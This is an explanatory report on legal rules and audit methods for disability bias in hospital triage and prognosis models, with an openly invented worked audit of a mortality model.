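Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 HHS added a provision on "patient care decision support tools". *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*, a guide by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that the term covers paper triage flowcharts as well as software. The provision would therefore apply to both Oregon's pandemic flowchart and a neural network.

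Hospitals must not discriminate through these tools. They must also make reasonable efforts to identify which tools use inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. The American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* gives the deadline for complying as 1 May 2025.

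The duty to search for risky tools covers a model's inputs, but many of the problems affecting disabled patients are in its labels. A hospital could check every input, find no field for disability, and never learn that the labels classed survivors who need daily help as failures. The general ban on discrimination would still apply, but nothing would have prompted the hospital to check the labels.

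In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the Section 1557 rule that concerned gender identity. The court left the provision on decision support tools in place, and HHS (2026) confirmed in June that the rest of the rule remains in force. It is less certain whether HHS will enforce the provision. The American College of Radiology mentions changed priorities, a reorganisation of the department and the removal of online guidance. No known case has applied this provision, or the ban on discriminatory value measures, to a trained triage or prognosis model.

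### Disclosure rules that are about to end

Since January 2025, companies that sell certified health record software have had to give hospitals 31 pieces of information, sometimes called a "model card", about each predictive tool they supply with it. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists some of them, including who built and paid for the tool, which patients it is for, its known risks, the data it was trained on and how well it works. The companies also had to manage the tools' risks. HIMSS adds that they had to disclose whether a tool used demographic data or assessments of a patient's health status. The national data standard includes disability in those assessments.

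A hospital could use this information to spot a model that nobody had tested on disabled patients. But none of the 31 items specifically covered how the developer had chosen or made the training labels, so a complete model card could still have left out whether deaths after doctors withdrew treatment counted as proof that the patients could not have recovered.

On 26 October 2026, the federal health records office, ONC, finalised a rule, HTI-5, that removes both the disclosure and the risk management requirements. ONC had proposed dropping 34 of the 60 criteria for certifying software, but the final rule drops 14. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) describes this as a significant retreat, but ONC kept its plan to end the model cards. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports their removal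 as part of an effort to cut companies' costs.

According to the law firm Reed Smith, ONC gave two reasons in the proposal: nobody had shown that model cards were useful in clinical practice, and the White House wanted less regulation of AI. The first reason is only partly convincing, because a hospital could use a model card to decide which model to buy even if its doctors never open one at the bedside.

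ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) sets the start date at 60 days after publication, on 27 December 2026, with some parts following on 1 January 2027, so the disclosure requirements formally remain in place in early December. After they end, hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts, though a small hospital may have little bargaining power.

### A score that names the disability

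Suppose a hospital is short of intensive care beds and uses a score that lowers the priority of anyone with a spinal cord injury. A 45-year-old with pneumonia and a spinal cord injury loses a bed because of that score.

If the designers lowered the priority because they thought life with paralysis was worth less, the hospital has broken the Section 504 rule. The patient might be able to prove this from the score's documentation, just as disability groups could point to written exclusions in the state protocols they challenged in 2020.

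The hospital would have a better defence if the points reflected a higher risk of dying from pneumonia. It would need good evidence for the size of the penalty, and that evidence would have to apply to this patient. A low spinal injury leaves the coughing muscles working, so a penalty that treated it like a high one could still amount to a stereotype. Because the score uses disability as an input, the hospital should also have identified the score under Section 1557 and tried to reduce the risk of discrimination.

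### A model that learns the association

Suppose the hospital uses a model with no field for disability. As in the earlier example, the model predicts a 25% risk of death for the patient with the spinal injury and 15% for the other patient, partly because it wrongly counts the home ventilator as emergency treatment. The hospital gives its last beds to patients with a predicted risk below 20%.

The ban on acting from a belief that a disabled life has less value is hard to apply here, because the model has no beliefs and the staff may have relied on its forecast in good faith. The ban on discriminatory value measures may not apply either, because a forecast of death does not put a value on extending life. The hospital might also argue that it had no duty under Section 1557 to flag the model, since ventilator use is not strictly a measure of disability.

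The patient would have a stronger argument under another part of the Section 504 rule, which prohibits eligibility criteria that tend to screen out disabled people unless the criteria are necessary. A cut-off that misinterprets ventilator use screens out people who use a ventilator at home, and a hospital would struggle to show that a cut-off based on that error was necessary.

The legal analysis could depend on which outcome the model is trained to predict. If that outcome were "death or dependence", the training data would record the survival of a patient who already depended on daily help as the same outcome as their death. Such a model looks much more like a measure that discounts life extension because of disability. No court is known to have decided this question.

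### What a complainant would have to prove

HHS's *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability in Programs or Activities* (2025) quotes Section 504, which protects a "qualified" disabled person from exclusion "solely by reason of" disability. A patient would have to show that they have a disability, that intensive care was medically suitable, that the hospital receives federal money and, most difficult, that the hospital limited their treatment because of the disability.

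For the learned association, an expert could enter the ventilator as part of the patient's usual state and run the model again. If the predicted risk fell from 25% to 18%, below the 20% cut-off, the patient lost the bed because of the mistake. If it fell only to 22%, the patient would have missed the cut-off anyway. The hospital could reply that any remaining gap was a true medical risk, so the patient would need to know how accurate the model was for other people who use ventilators at home. A single hospital may have treated too few of them to measure this.

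Courts also disagree about whether the law covers harm that nobody intended. In *Alexander v. Choate* (1985), the Supreme Court observed that Congress had seen disability discrimination as mostly a product of "thoughtlessness and indifference", not hostility, although the Court rejected the claim in that case. In the 2024 rule, HHS cites decisions from seven federal appeals courts supporting a broad reading of the law, and one from 2019 that went the other way. A patient's chances of winning might therefore depend on where the hospital is. Federal help is also less likely now, because an April 2025 executive order told agencies to give low priority to cases that rest on unequal effects rather than proof of intent.

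The hospital or the vendor holds almost all the evidence. Patients can ask for their medical records, but these may not mention a model's prediction and will not include the model's code, labels or test results. A patient who sues can demand such documents during the case, but first has to state a plausible claim without them. The vendor may then argue that they are trade secrets. Model cards would have helped only to a limited extent, since companies had to give them to the software's users, not to patients.

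A patient can instead complain to the HHS Office for Civil Rights, which can require a hospital to open its records. The complaint is usually due within 180 days of the discrimination, and the patient may not have learned by then that a model was involved. The office has helped individual patients. ACL, a federal agency for older and disabled people, describes a complaint about UNC Health Care that ended in January 2019, when the hospital system agreed to correct a patient's records to show that the patient could be considered for a transplant list. Investigating a model would require more technical work and would depend on the government's willingness to pursue the case. NPR's *Trump administration reverses stance on integration of people with disabilities* (2026) reports that in the Texas case, the Justice Department declined to defend the government's own rules.

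Patients can also sue under Section 504 themselves, and HHS (2026) acknowledges that they may obtain court orders and legal fees. But the Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that they can't recover money for emotional distress, so a patient who survived despite being denied a bed might have little compensation to claim.

### Emergency triage under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk. Their developers will have to document how they collected and labelled their data and what they assumed the data measured, and check for biases that could lead to discrimination. These duties address the choice of labels more directly than any of the American rules do. A developer who used "death or dependence" as a label would have to explain that choice, though the Act would not automatically forbid it.

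The Act also addresses access to evidence. Public hospitals will have to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system of this kind. A person significantly affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's part in it. The patient would at least learn from the explanation that a model was used, though they would not get access to the model itself.

The main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. A model that forecasts recovery on an ordinary ward is not an emergency triage system, so it may count as high-risk only because it is a medical device, in which case the later date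 applies.

### The German triage rulings

In December 2021, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled in favour of disabled people who feared that doctors would pass them over if intensive care ran short during the pandemic. The German constitution says that nobody may be disadvantaged because of disability, and the court found that parliament had violated it by doing nothing to protect disabled people in triage. The court accepted that doctors could consider a patient's chance of surviving the current illness. But it warned that professional guidelines, which treated frailty and other illnesses as signs of a poor outlook, could lead doctors to assume too readily that a disabled patient would not survive.

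Parliament responded in 2022 with a law that allowed doctors, during shortages caused by infectious disease, to choose between patients only by their current, short-term chance of survival. The law specifically excluded quality of life, frailty and longer-term life expectancy as criteria, and it prohibited taking treatment away from one patient to give it to another who was more likely to survive. A model trained on QALYs or ten-year survival could not have been used for triage under this law. A forecast of short-term survival could have been lawful if it was accurate for disabled patients.

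Doctors then challenged the law, and in a decision published in November 2025 the court struck down the law's triage rules. It held that the rules restricted doctors' professional freedom and that the power to make them belonged to Germany's 16 states, not the federal parliament. The court did not withdraw its 2021 finding that lawmakers must protect disabled people, but its second decision left Germany without national rules on how to do so.

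## What disability organisations ask of audits, and how to carry one out

Patients can rarely find out for themselves that a model has treated disabled people unfairly. Disability organisations therefore want hospitals to audit each model's data, predictions and effects on patients, preferably before using it on a ward.

### Four sets of proposals

The organisations worked out many of their demands during the pandemic, when triage rules were still written documents. The Center for Public Representation's *Evaluation Framework for Crisis Standard of Care Plans* (2020), written with four other disability groups and the law professor Samuel Bagenstos, lists eleven questions for checking a rationing plan. One is whether the plan adjusts SOFA scores for disabled patients. If a hospital doesn't want to change the score itself, the groups suggest raising the cut-offs for a patient whose usual score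 is high.

DREDF's *Disability Bias in Clinical Algorithms* (2023) makes seven recommendations to healthcare organisations about software. DREDF admits that most advocacy groups, including itself, lack the technical capacity to tell when a hospital is using AI or to recognise bias in it. It therefore wants hospitals to prove they chose their tools carefully, instead of leaving patients to prove they didn't.

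Aboulafia and Claypool wrote *Building A Disability-Inclusive AI Ecosystem* (2025) for the Center for Democracy and Technology and the American Association of People with Disabilities. One of their examples is software that scores patients' risk of opioid addiction partly by how many doctors and pharmacies they visit. People with complicated illnesses visit many of both, and according to research they cite, about 20% of the patients flagged as "doctor shoppers" have cancer.

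The most detailed list comes from fifteen members of the Consortium for Constituents with Disabilities (2026), a coalition of national organisations, who wrote to HHS in February 2026. The table compares the four:

| | Center for Public Representation, 2020 | DREDF, 2023 | Aboulafia and Claypool, 2025 | Consortium for Constituents with Disabilities, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Plans for rationing care | Algorithms in healthcare | AI in hospitals | AI in clinical care and benefits |
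| Disclosure | Real-time public reports on triage decisions and appeals | Which tools, for which patients, and when staff override them | No specific proposal for healthcare | AI use, training data, and known limits and biases |
| Testing before use | Eleven questions about the written plan | Hospital documents how it chose an unbiased tool | Audit of effects on disabled people | Compulsory testing, including accessibility |
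| Disability data | Demographic details in triage records | Detailed data that patients give voluntarily | No specific proposal for healthcare | Published results for separate groups |
| Appeals | Prompt and accessible | Plain-language notice, and an appeal that examines the tool | No specific proposal for healthcare | Notice, correction of records and appeals |
| Independent review | Monitoring by the state | Outside oversight for as long as the tool is in use | HHS to consider requiring audits of tools already in use | Medical judgement free of conflicts of interest |
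| Disabled people's role | None stated | "Equal stakeholders" in ethics review | Involvement in auditing, as a general aim | Partners in design, testing and use |

The four lists overlap partly because the same organisations were involved. DREDF helped to write the 2020 framework and signed the 2026 letter, which quotes Aboulafia and Claypool at length. The overlap is good evidence of what the large American disability groups want, but the lists are not four independent confirmations that the measures would work.

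They differ most on whom to trust. Aboulafia and Claypool ask hospitals to audit their own tools but do not say who should do this. The Consortium does not want the public to depend on developers' own staff or on auditors the developers hire. It also considers a "human in the loop" too weak a safeguard, and wants a doctor with no conflict of interest to decide what is medically necessary. Aboulafia and Claypool explain that a human check may fail because people tend to defer to a computer's recommendation, which makes it hard to tell whether a doctor agreed with it or just went along with it.

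None of the four sets of recommendations for healthcare mentions training labels, although the Consortium's letter criticises the use of health spending as a proxy for need. A hospital could follow every recommendation without checking what its model was trained to predict. By contrast, Accessibility Standards Canada's *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), a voluntary national standard, requires organisations that adopt it to prevent biased labels and proxies, and to tell the people affected which labels and proxies they used in training.

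### How an audit can approve a bad model

The Consortium warns that some audits "may inappropriately validate a flawed tool", but does not say which methods it means. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, show how this could happen. They built unfairness into artificial patient data and tested an audit procedure on it, so they knew what the audit should find. They point out that a clean result can mean that the model is fair, that the auditor tested the wrong features, or that the group was too small for a problem to show up. The printed report looks the same in each case. A biased label can also produce a clean result, as in the health-spending case.

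Hospitals also have no standard audit procedure to follow. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* notes that researchers have published checklists for thinking about bias but have not agreed on a quantitative method for routinely checking models in use.

No known published audit compares how a triage or prognosis model treats disabled and nondisabled patients. The nearest is a study of 9,618 Welsh hospital patients with learning disabilities, *Equitable hospital length of stay prediction for patients with learning disabilities* (Abakasanga, Kousovista and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a model to predict, from information available in the first 24 hours, which admissions would last four days or more. The model had an area under the curve of about 0.76. The researchers checked its fairness between ethnic groups, but everyone in the data had a learning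 disability, so the study can't show whether a general hospital model would work as well for these patients as for others.

Fairness checks usually cover characteristics other than disability. *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (2026), for example, reports results for 62,285 hospital stays by race, age, gender and insurance.

### What the model predicts and what staff do with it

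There is no real audit to describe, so the rest of this section follows an invented one. A hospital group wants to install a model that estimates each intensive care patient's risk of dying in hospital. The developer trained it on 20,000 past stays, of which 3,000 (15%) ended in death. When the predicted risk reaches 40%, a message prompts doctors to discuss with the patient or family whether to continue intensive treatment.

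The auditor starts by writing down three things:

- What the label records: whether the patient died before leaving hospital.
- What the doctors and family need to know: whether the patient would survive if treatment continued.
- What the prediction sets off: a conversation that may end with doctors withdrawing treatment.

This already reveals a problem, because the label includes deaths that followed a decision to stop treatment.

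Which errors matter most also depends on how the prediction is used. Roy and colleagues point out that if a mortality model underestimates risk, a patient may get worse without enough attention, and that if it overestimates risk, a patient who would have survived may face a premature conversation about the goals of treatment. Here the message is meant to start that conversation, so the auditor looks mainly for false alarms among disabled patients.

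A new use of the model would need a new audit. In *Predictably unequal*, Paulus and Kent (2020) argue that fairness becomes a particular concern when nearly everyone would want the same decision, as when a score determines who gets scarce treatment. If the group later used its model to allocate beds, a high score could lead to a patient being refused a bed, as well as to a difficult conversation.

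### Who made the label, and after which decisions

Deaths are easy to record correctly, so the auditor concentrates on what happened before them. Of the 20,000 stays, 400 have a recorded disability. Sixty of those 400 ended in death (15%), the same rate as for the other stays. The auditor finds that doctors limited treatment before 42 of these 60 deaths (70%), compared with 1,176 of the 2,940 other deaths (40%).

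The difference might have a medical explanation, such as more severe illness. The auditor checks this by training a second model on the same records to predict treatment limits instead of death. Schoeffer and colleagues built a similar model for their coma patients to help correct for missing outcomes. It predicted fairly well whose treatment had continued, with an area under the curve of 0.82. If adding disability to such a model raises the predicted chance of a treatment limit for equally ill patients, doctors have probably treated disabled patients differently, and the main model may have learned from the results.

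The auditor then reads the 42 files to see why doctors limited treatment:

| Reason in the file | Patients |
|---|---|
| Low chance of survival | 14 |
| The patient's own earlier wishes | 10 |
| Expected quality of life, as judged by staff | 12 |
| No reason given | 6 |

Only the first 14 files contain a medical reason to think that the patient would have died anyway. Doctors were right to respect the wishes of the next 10 patients, but a refusal of treatment does not show whether treatment would have worked. The 12 judgements about quality of life are the clearest warning. The National Council on Disability (2026), a federal advisory agency, told the US Senate that physicians' mistaken assumptions about disabled patients' values and expectations contribute to unequal health outcomes.

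### Finding the disabled patients

Four hundred is only 2% of the stays, and the true number is almost certainly higher. In the Chicago study of patients without voice boxes, diagnosis codes identified 29 of the 81 patients. To find more of these patients, the auditor can search the notes for mentions of wheelchairs, home ventilators and communication aids, and the hospital can ask patients about disability when they arrive.

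The number matters because a small group gives imprecise results. If 15% of 400 patients die, the 95% interval around that rate extends

1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 400) = 0.035

or 3.5 percentage points, in each direction. Suppose the model overestimates disabled patients' risk by 3 points. An error of that size lies inside the interval, so the auditor could not distinguish it from chance. A standard statistical test would miss it about six times in ten. The interval shrinks slowly as the group grows:

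| Disabled patients in the data | 95% interval at 15% mortality |
|---|---|
| 100 | 7.0 points either way |
| 400 | 3.5 points either way |
| 1,100 | 2.1 points either way |
| 4,900 | 1.0 point either way |

If a search of the notes raised the total from 400 to 1,100, the test would miss a 3-point error only about one time in five. But if the auditor split the original 400 into four groups of 100 by type of disability, even a 6-point error in one group could look like chance. The rest of the example uses the 400, since many hospitals would have no more.

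The auditor should also record how long each patient has had the disability and whether the hospital made the adjustments they needed. DREDF (2024) notes that health records contain little or no information about such needs. The Consortium explains that if patients with a speech disability get no extra time to describe their symptoms, they may do badly for that reason, but a model without this information will associate the bad results with the disability instead.

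### Retraining with other labels

Next, the auditor trains the same kind of model several times, changes only the label, and counts how many patients reach the 40% threshold each time. The results might look like this:

| Label | Disabled patients at 40% or more (of 400) | Other patients at 40% or more (of 19,600) |
|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 48 (12.0%) | 1,568 (8.0%) |
| Died in hospital, leaving out deaths after treatment limits | 26 (6.5%) | 1,215 (6.2%) |
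| Died in hospital, with expert estimates for deaths after treatment limits | 30 (7.5%) | 1,313 (6.7%) |
| Died, or left hospital needing daily help | 124 (31.0%) | 2,156 (11.0%) |

With the original label, the model flags disabled patients 1.5 times as often as others. With expert estimates, this falls to about 1.1 times. With the last label, it rises to almost three times, largely because many disabled patients needed daily help before they fell ill.

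The change in the total can be smaller than the number of patients affected. The number of disabled patients above the threshold falls by 18 when the expert estimates replace the original label, but this could mean that 21 patients dropped below it and 3 others rose above it. In that case, the auditor should report all 24, or 6% of the disabled patients, because the developer's choice of label determines whether the message appears for each of them.

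The usual accuracy figures may not show this. In the coma study, ten ways of handling indeterminate labels produced almost the same area under the curve but very different forecasts for the patients whose treatment had ended.

The auditor can't assume that the experts' version is correct, and that version also depends on how the developer turns each expert's range into a single number. Shen and colleagues repeated their analysis with lower values and midpoints instead of the top of each range. An auditor should do the same and see whether the 24 patients still change sides. It also helps to separate the patients on whom the experts agreed from those on whom they disagreed. When Shen and colleagues pulled a model strongly towards the experts' average, it predicted very low chances of recovery even for patients whom every expert had put above 1%.

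The number of flagged patients here changes a lot from one label to another, so the developer needs to justify the choice of label.

### Why good calibration does not clear the model

The auditor next compares predictions with recorded outcomes. The original model predicted an average risk of death of 15% for the 400 disabled patients, and 60 of them (15%) died. A conventional audit might stop here and approve the model.

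But suppose that 12 of the 42 disabled patients who died after treatment limits would have survived with full treatment. Their risk with full treatment was then

(60 − 12) ÷ 400 = 12%

and the model overestimates it by 3 points. More data would not expose this error. If a hundred hospitals with the same habits pooled their records, the auditor would have 40,000 disabled patients and a very narrow interval, but the comparison would still be between a predicted 15% and a recorded 15%. Shen and colleagues make the general point that ordinary calibration is undefined for patients whose outcome nobody could observe, and these are the patients for whom an accurate probability matters most.

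The same deaths can hide false alarms. The original model flagged 48 disabled patients, of whom 26 died and 22 survived. There were 340 disabled survivors in all, so the apparent false-alarm rate is 22 ÷ 340, or 6.5%, compared with 4.2% for other patients. If 8 of the 26 flagged patients who died would have survived with full treatment, those 8 were false alarms that the records count as correct predictions. There were then really 30 false alarms among 352 potential survivors, a rate of 8.5%.

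Even the apparent gap is uncertain. With 340 survivors, the interval around 6.5% runs from about 4% to 9%, which includes the other patients' rate. An audit that reported only "no significant difference" would falsely reassure readers. It should also report the interval and how large an error it could have missed.

Checking calibration by group is still worthwhile because it can catch errors unrelated to treatment limits. The check should cover predictions near the threshold as well as the overall average, because Roy and colleagues warn that an average can hide large errors in one part of the scale. But only 48 disabled patients in the example had predictions above 40%, so the interval around their death rate extends about 14 points either way.

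The hospital should choose its main measure before it sees the results. Paulus and Kent show that common definitions of fairness conflict, so a developer who can choose afterwards will probably find one that the model satisfies.

Recalibrating the predictions for disabled patients may not repair a gap. In Roy and colleagues' artificial data, recalibrating each group separately reduced the gap in error rates in only 19 of 48 runs. If the labels are biased, recalibration could also do harm, because it would fit the predictions more closely to deaths that doctors' decisions had caused.

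### Paired tests

In a paired test, the auditor takes 300 records of patients without a disability, adds a long-standing spinal injury, a home ventilator and an inability to speak to each, and leaves every measurement of the acute illness unchanged. This doesn't require a large group of disabled patients or correct labels. Suppose 36 patients rise above the 40% threshold and 6 fall below it. This model always produces the same output for the same record, so the added details caused all 42 changes.

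Some of the increase may be medically justified, so the auditor adds the details one at a time. If the home ventilator alone moves 24 patients over the threshold, the model is probably treating it as emergency treatment. The developer can add a field for equipment the patient normally uses, retrain the model and repeat the test.

If the hospital group also uses a language model to summarise patients' notes or suggest how urgently to treat them, the auditor needs pairs of written descriptions. The triage audit by Aljohani and colleagues is a good template. They repeated it on 245 cases written in the style of a triage handbook, to see whether the pattern extended beyond one hospital's patients.

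A paired test can fail without warning if the auditor changes the wrong details. One part of Roy and colleagues' procedure altered particular columns of data to find out why a model was unfair. It gave the right answer in all 144 controlled cases. When applied to the wrong columns, it missed all 48 cases where the model itself was at fault, and nothing in its output indicated a failure. Disabled people can help choose which details to change, because they know what hospital staff tend to misread. An auditor might think to change a diagnosis code but not a note that the patient communicates by blinking.

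### Reviewers who can stop the model

By this stage the auditor has found a difference in treatment limits, a label that decides the result for 6% of disabled patients, and a ventilator field that the model handles incorrectly. Deciding whether these problems are bad enough to stop the project partly means judging how much risk disabled patients should bear, and a statistician has no special authority to make that judgement.

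Organisations that adopt the Canadian standard must set limits for unacceptable risk together with national disability organisations. Before buying a system that affects disabled people, they must pay disabled people or their organisations to test its accessibility and assess its impact, and have neutral experts verify that it meets the criteria. The contract must also allow the buyer to halt or end the purchase if the system later fails to meet the criteria.

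None of the four American proposals explicitly gives disabled reviewers the power to stop a model, though DREDF's call for "equal stakeholders" comes close. Such a power would be useful because a hospital can easily ignore advice once it has paid for software and trained its staff. The main argument against it is that the hospital, not the reviewers, is legally responsible for its patients. A mistaken veto could also delay a tool that would save lives, including disabled people's lives.

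One compromise would be to let reviewers suspend a model's launch. The hospital group might recruit nine reviewers, among them people who use ventilators, people who do not speak, and people with intellectual disabilities who have support to take part. Before seeing any results, the reviewers and the hospital would agree not to launch the model if a reasonable change of label moved more than 5% of disabled patients across the threshold. If the audit then found 6%, the launch would stop. The hospital's board could overrule the reviewers only if it published its reasons.

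The developer could then correct the ventilator field, retrain the model with expert estimates, and show doctors a range of forecasts instead of a single figure. The hospital could also drop the message about stopping treatment and use the model only to decide which patients nurses should watch more closely. The auditor would need to repeat the relevant tests after any of these changes.

After the launch, the hospital should record how often the message appears for disabled patients, what doctors do next, and when they disagree with it. DREDF wants outside oversight to continue as long as a hospital uses such a tool. An automatic alarm for growing unfairness would help, but the hospital would have to tune it on data from its own patients. Roy and colleagues found that an alarm setting adjusted to one set of artificial patients did not transfer to another.

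### Privacy and small groups

An audit requires more data about disability, which some patients would prefer not to give. The Canadian standard notes that disability data is often so distinctive that it can identify a person. If a hospital has treated only one home ventilator user in their forties, a table giving the outcome for "ventilator users aged 40 to 49" could reveal whether that person lived.

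Hospitals can reduce the privacy risk by keeping the analysis inside a secure system and publishing no figures for very small groups. The Welsh study did this, using anonymised records in a national research database that researchers can use only under strict conditions. DREDF wants patients to give disability information voluntarily. This protects their choice, but the people who decline may differ from those who agree, which would make the audit less reliable. The Consortium's demand for public results by group also conflicts with privacy when a group is tiny. Hospitals could reasonably publish results for broad groups and let the reviewers see more detail in confidence.

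If ten hospital groups like the one in the example pooled their data, they would have 4,000 disabled patients and an interval of about 1.1 points either way. That would help with common disabilities, but for a rare condition even a national total may be too small. The Canadian standard therefore does not allow organisations to postpone protective measures merely because they can't quantify a serious risk. It also warns that disabled people may remain statistical outliers even when the data include them in proportion to their numbers, so it requires informed consent and an equivalent alternative, such as a decision by a person with relevant expertise. An unconscious patient can't give that consent, so a hospital would have to ask the patient's representative or decide without the model.

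### Cost and secrecy

Expert review is the most time-consuming part of the audit. In the coma study, three or more experts met for an hour to review about four patients. At that rate, estimates for all 1,218 deaths after treatment limits would take about 910 hours of experts' time. Reviewing only the 42 disabled patients and 42 similar patients without a disability would take 63 hours. Those cases would be too few to train a new model, but they could show whether experts see more missed chances of survival among the disabled patients. The calibration checks and paired tests take much less staff time because they are mostly automated.

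Statistical methods can sometimes reduce the number of records an audit needs to check by also using unchecked ones. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) combined 872 patients whose depression status had been verified with 28,766 whose status had not, to test a model's fairness by race. A similar method could save time when a doctor can establish the truth by reading a file, but it can't show how a patient would have fared with a treatment they never had.

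DREDF argues that healthcare organisations should pay for audits, because they create the demand for these tools and have the resources to check them. This argument is more convincing for a large hospital group than for a small rural hospital, which might share an audit with other hospitals that use the same model.

Vendors may refuse access, saying their models and data are trade secrets. According to the Consortium, companies' control of the data often makes independent testing nearly impossible. But a hospital can do much of this audit without the vendor's training data. It can study treatment limits in its own records, compare the model's predictions with its patients' outcomes, and run paired tests if the vendor lets it enter altered records. To test other labels, it could train a substitute model on its own data. The results would show how much the choice of label can matter, though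 they would not apply exactly to the vendor's model.

The hospital has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract. Federal disclosure rules are about to end, so it would need to ask in writing for a description of the training labels, permission to test the model and a right to cancel. If a vendor won't say what its model was trained to predict, the hospital has a good reason to buy a different model.

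### When disabled reviewers disagree

The nine reviewers may well disagree about the model, and a majority vote could be unfair to those the model affects most. If two of the nine use ventilators at home, the other seven could outvote them on the ventilator field. The hospital could instead let any two reviewers pause the launch until the developer has answered their concern. It could also publish both the concern and the answer. This might cause more delays, so the pause should have a time limit.

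Some disagreements will be about the model's purpose. One reviewer may fear that the message will persuade doctors to give up on disabled patients too soon. Another may welcome it because they dread being kept alive in a state they would not want, and would like doctors to raise the subject early. The hospital could meet both concerns by offering the conversation to every patient, or their family, after a fixed number of days in intensive care. It would then not need a prediction to decide who is offered the conversation.
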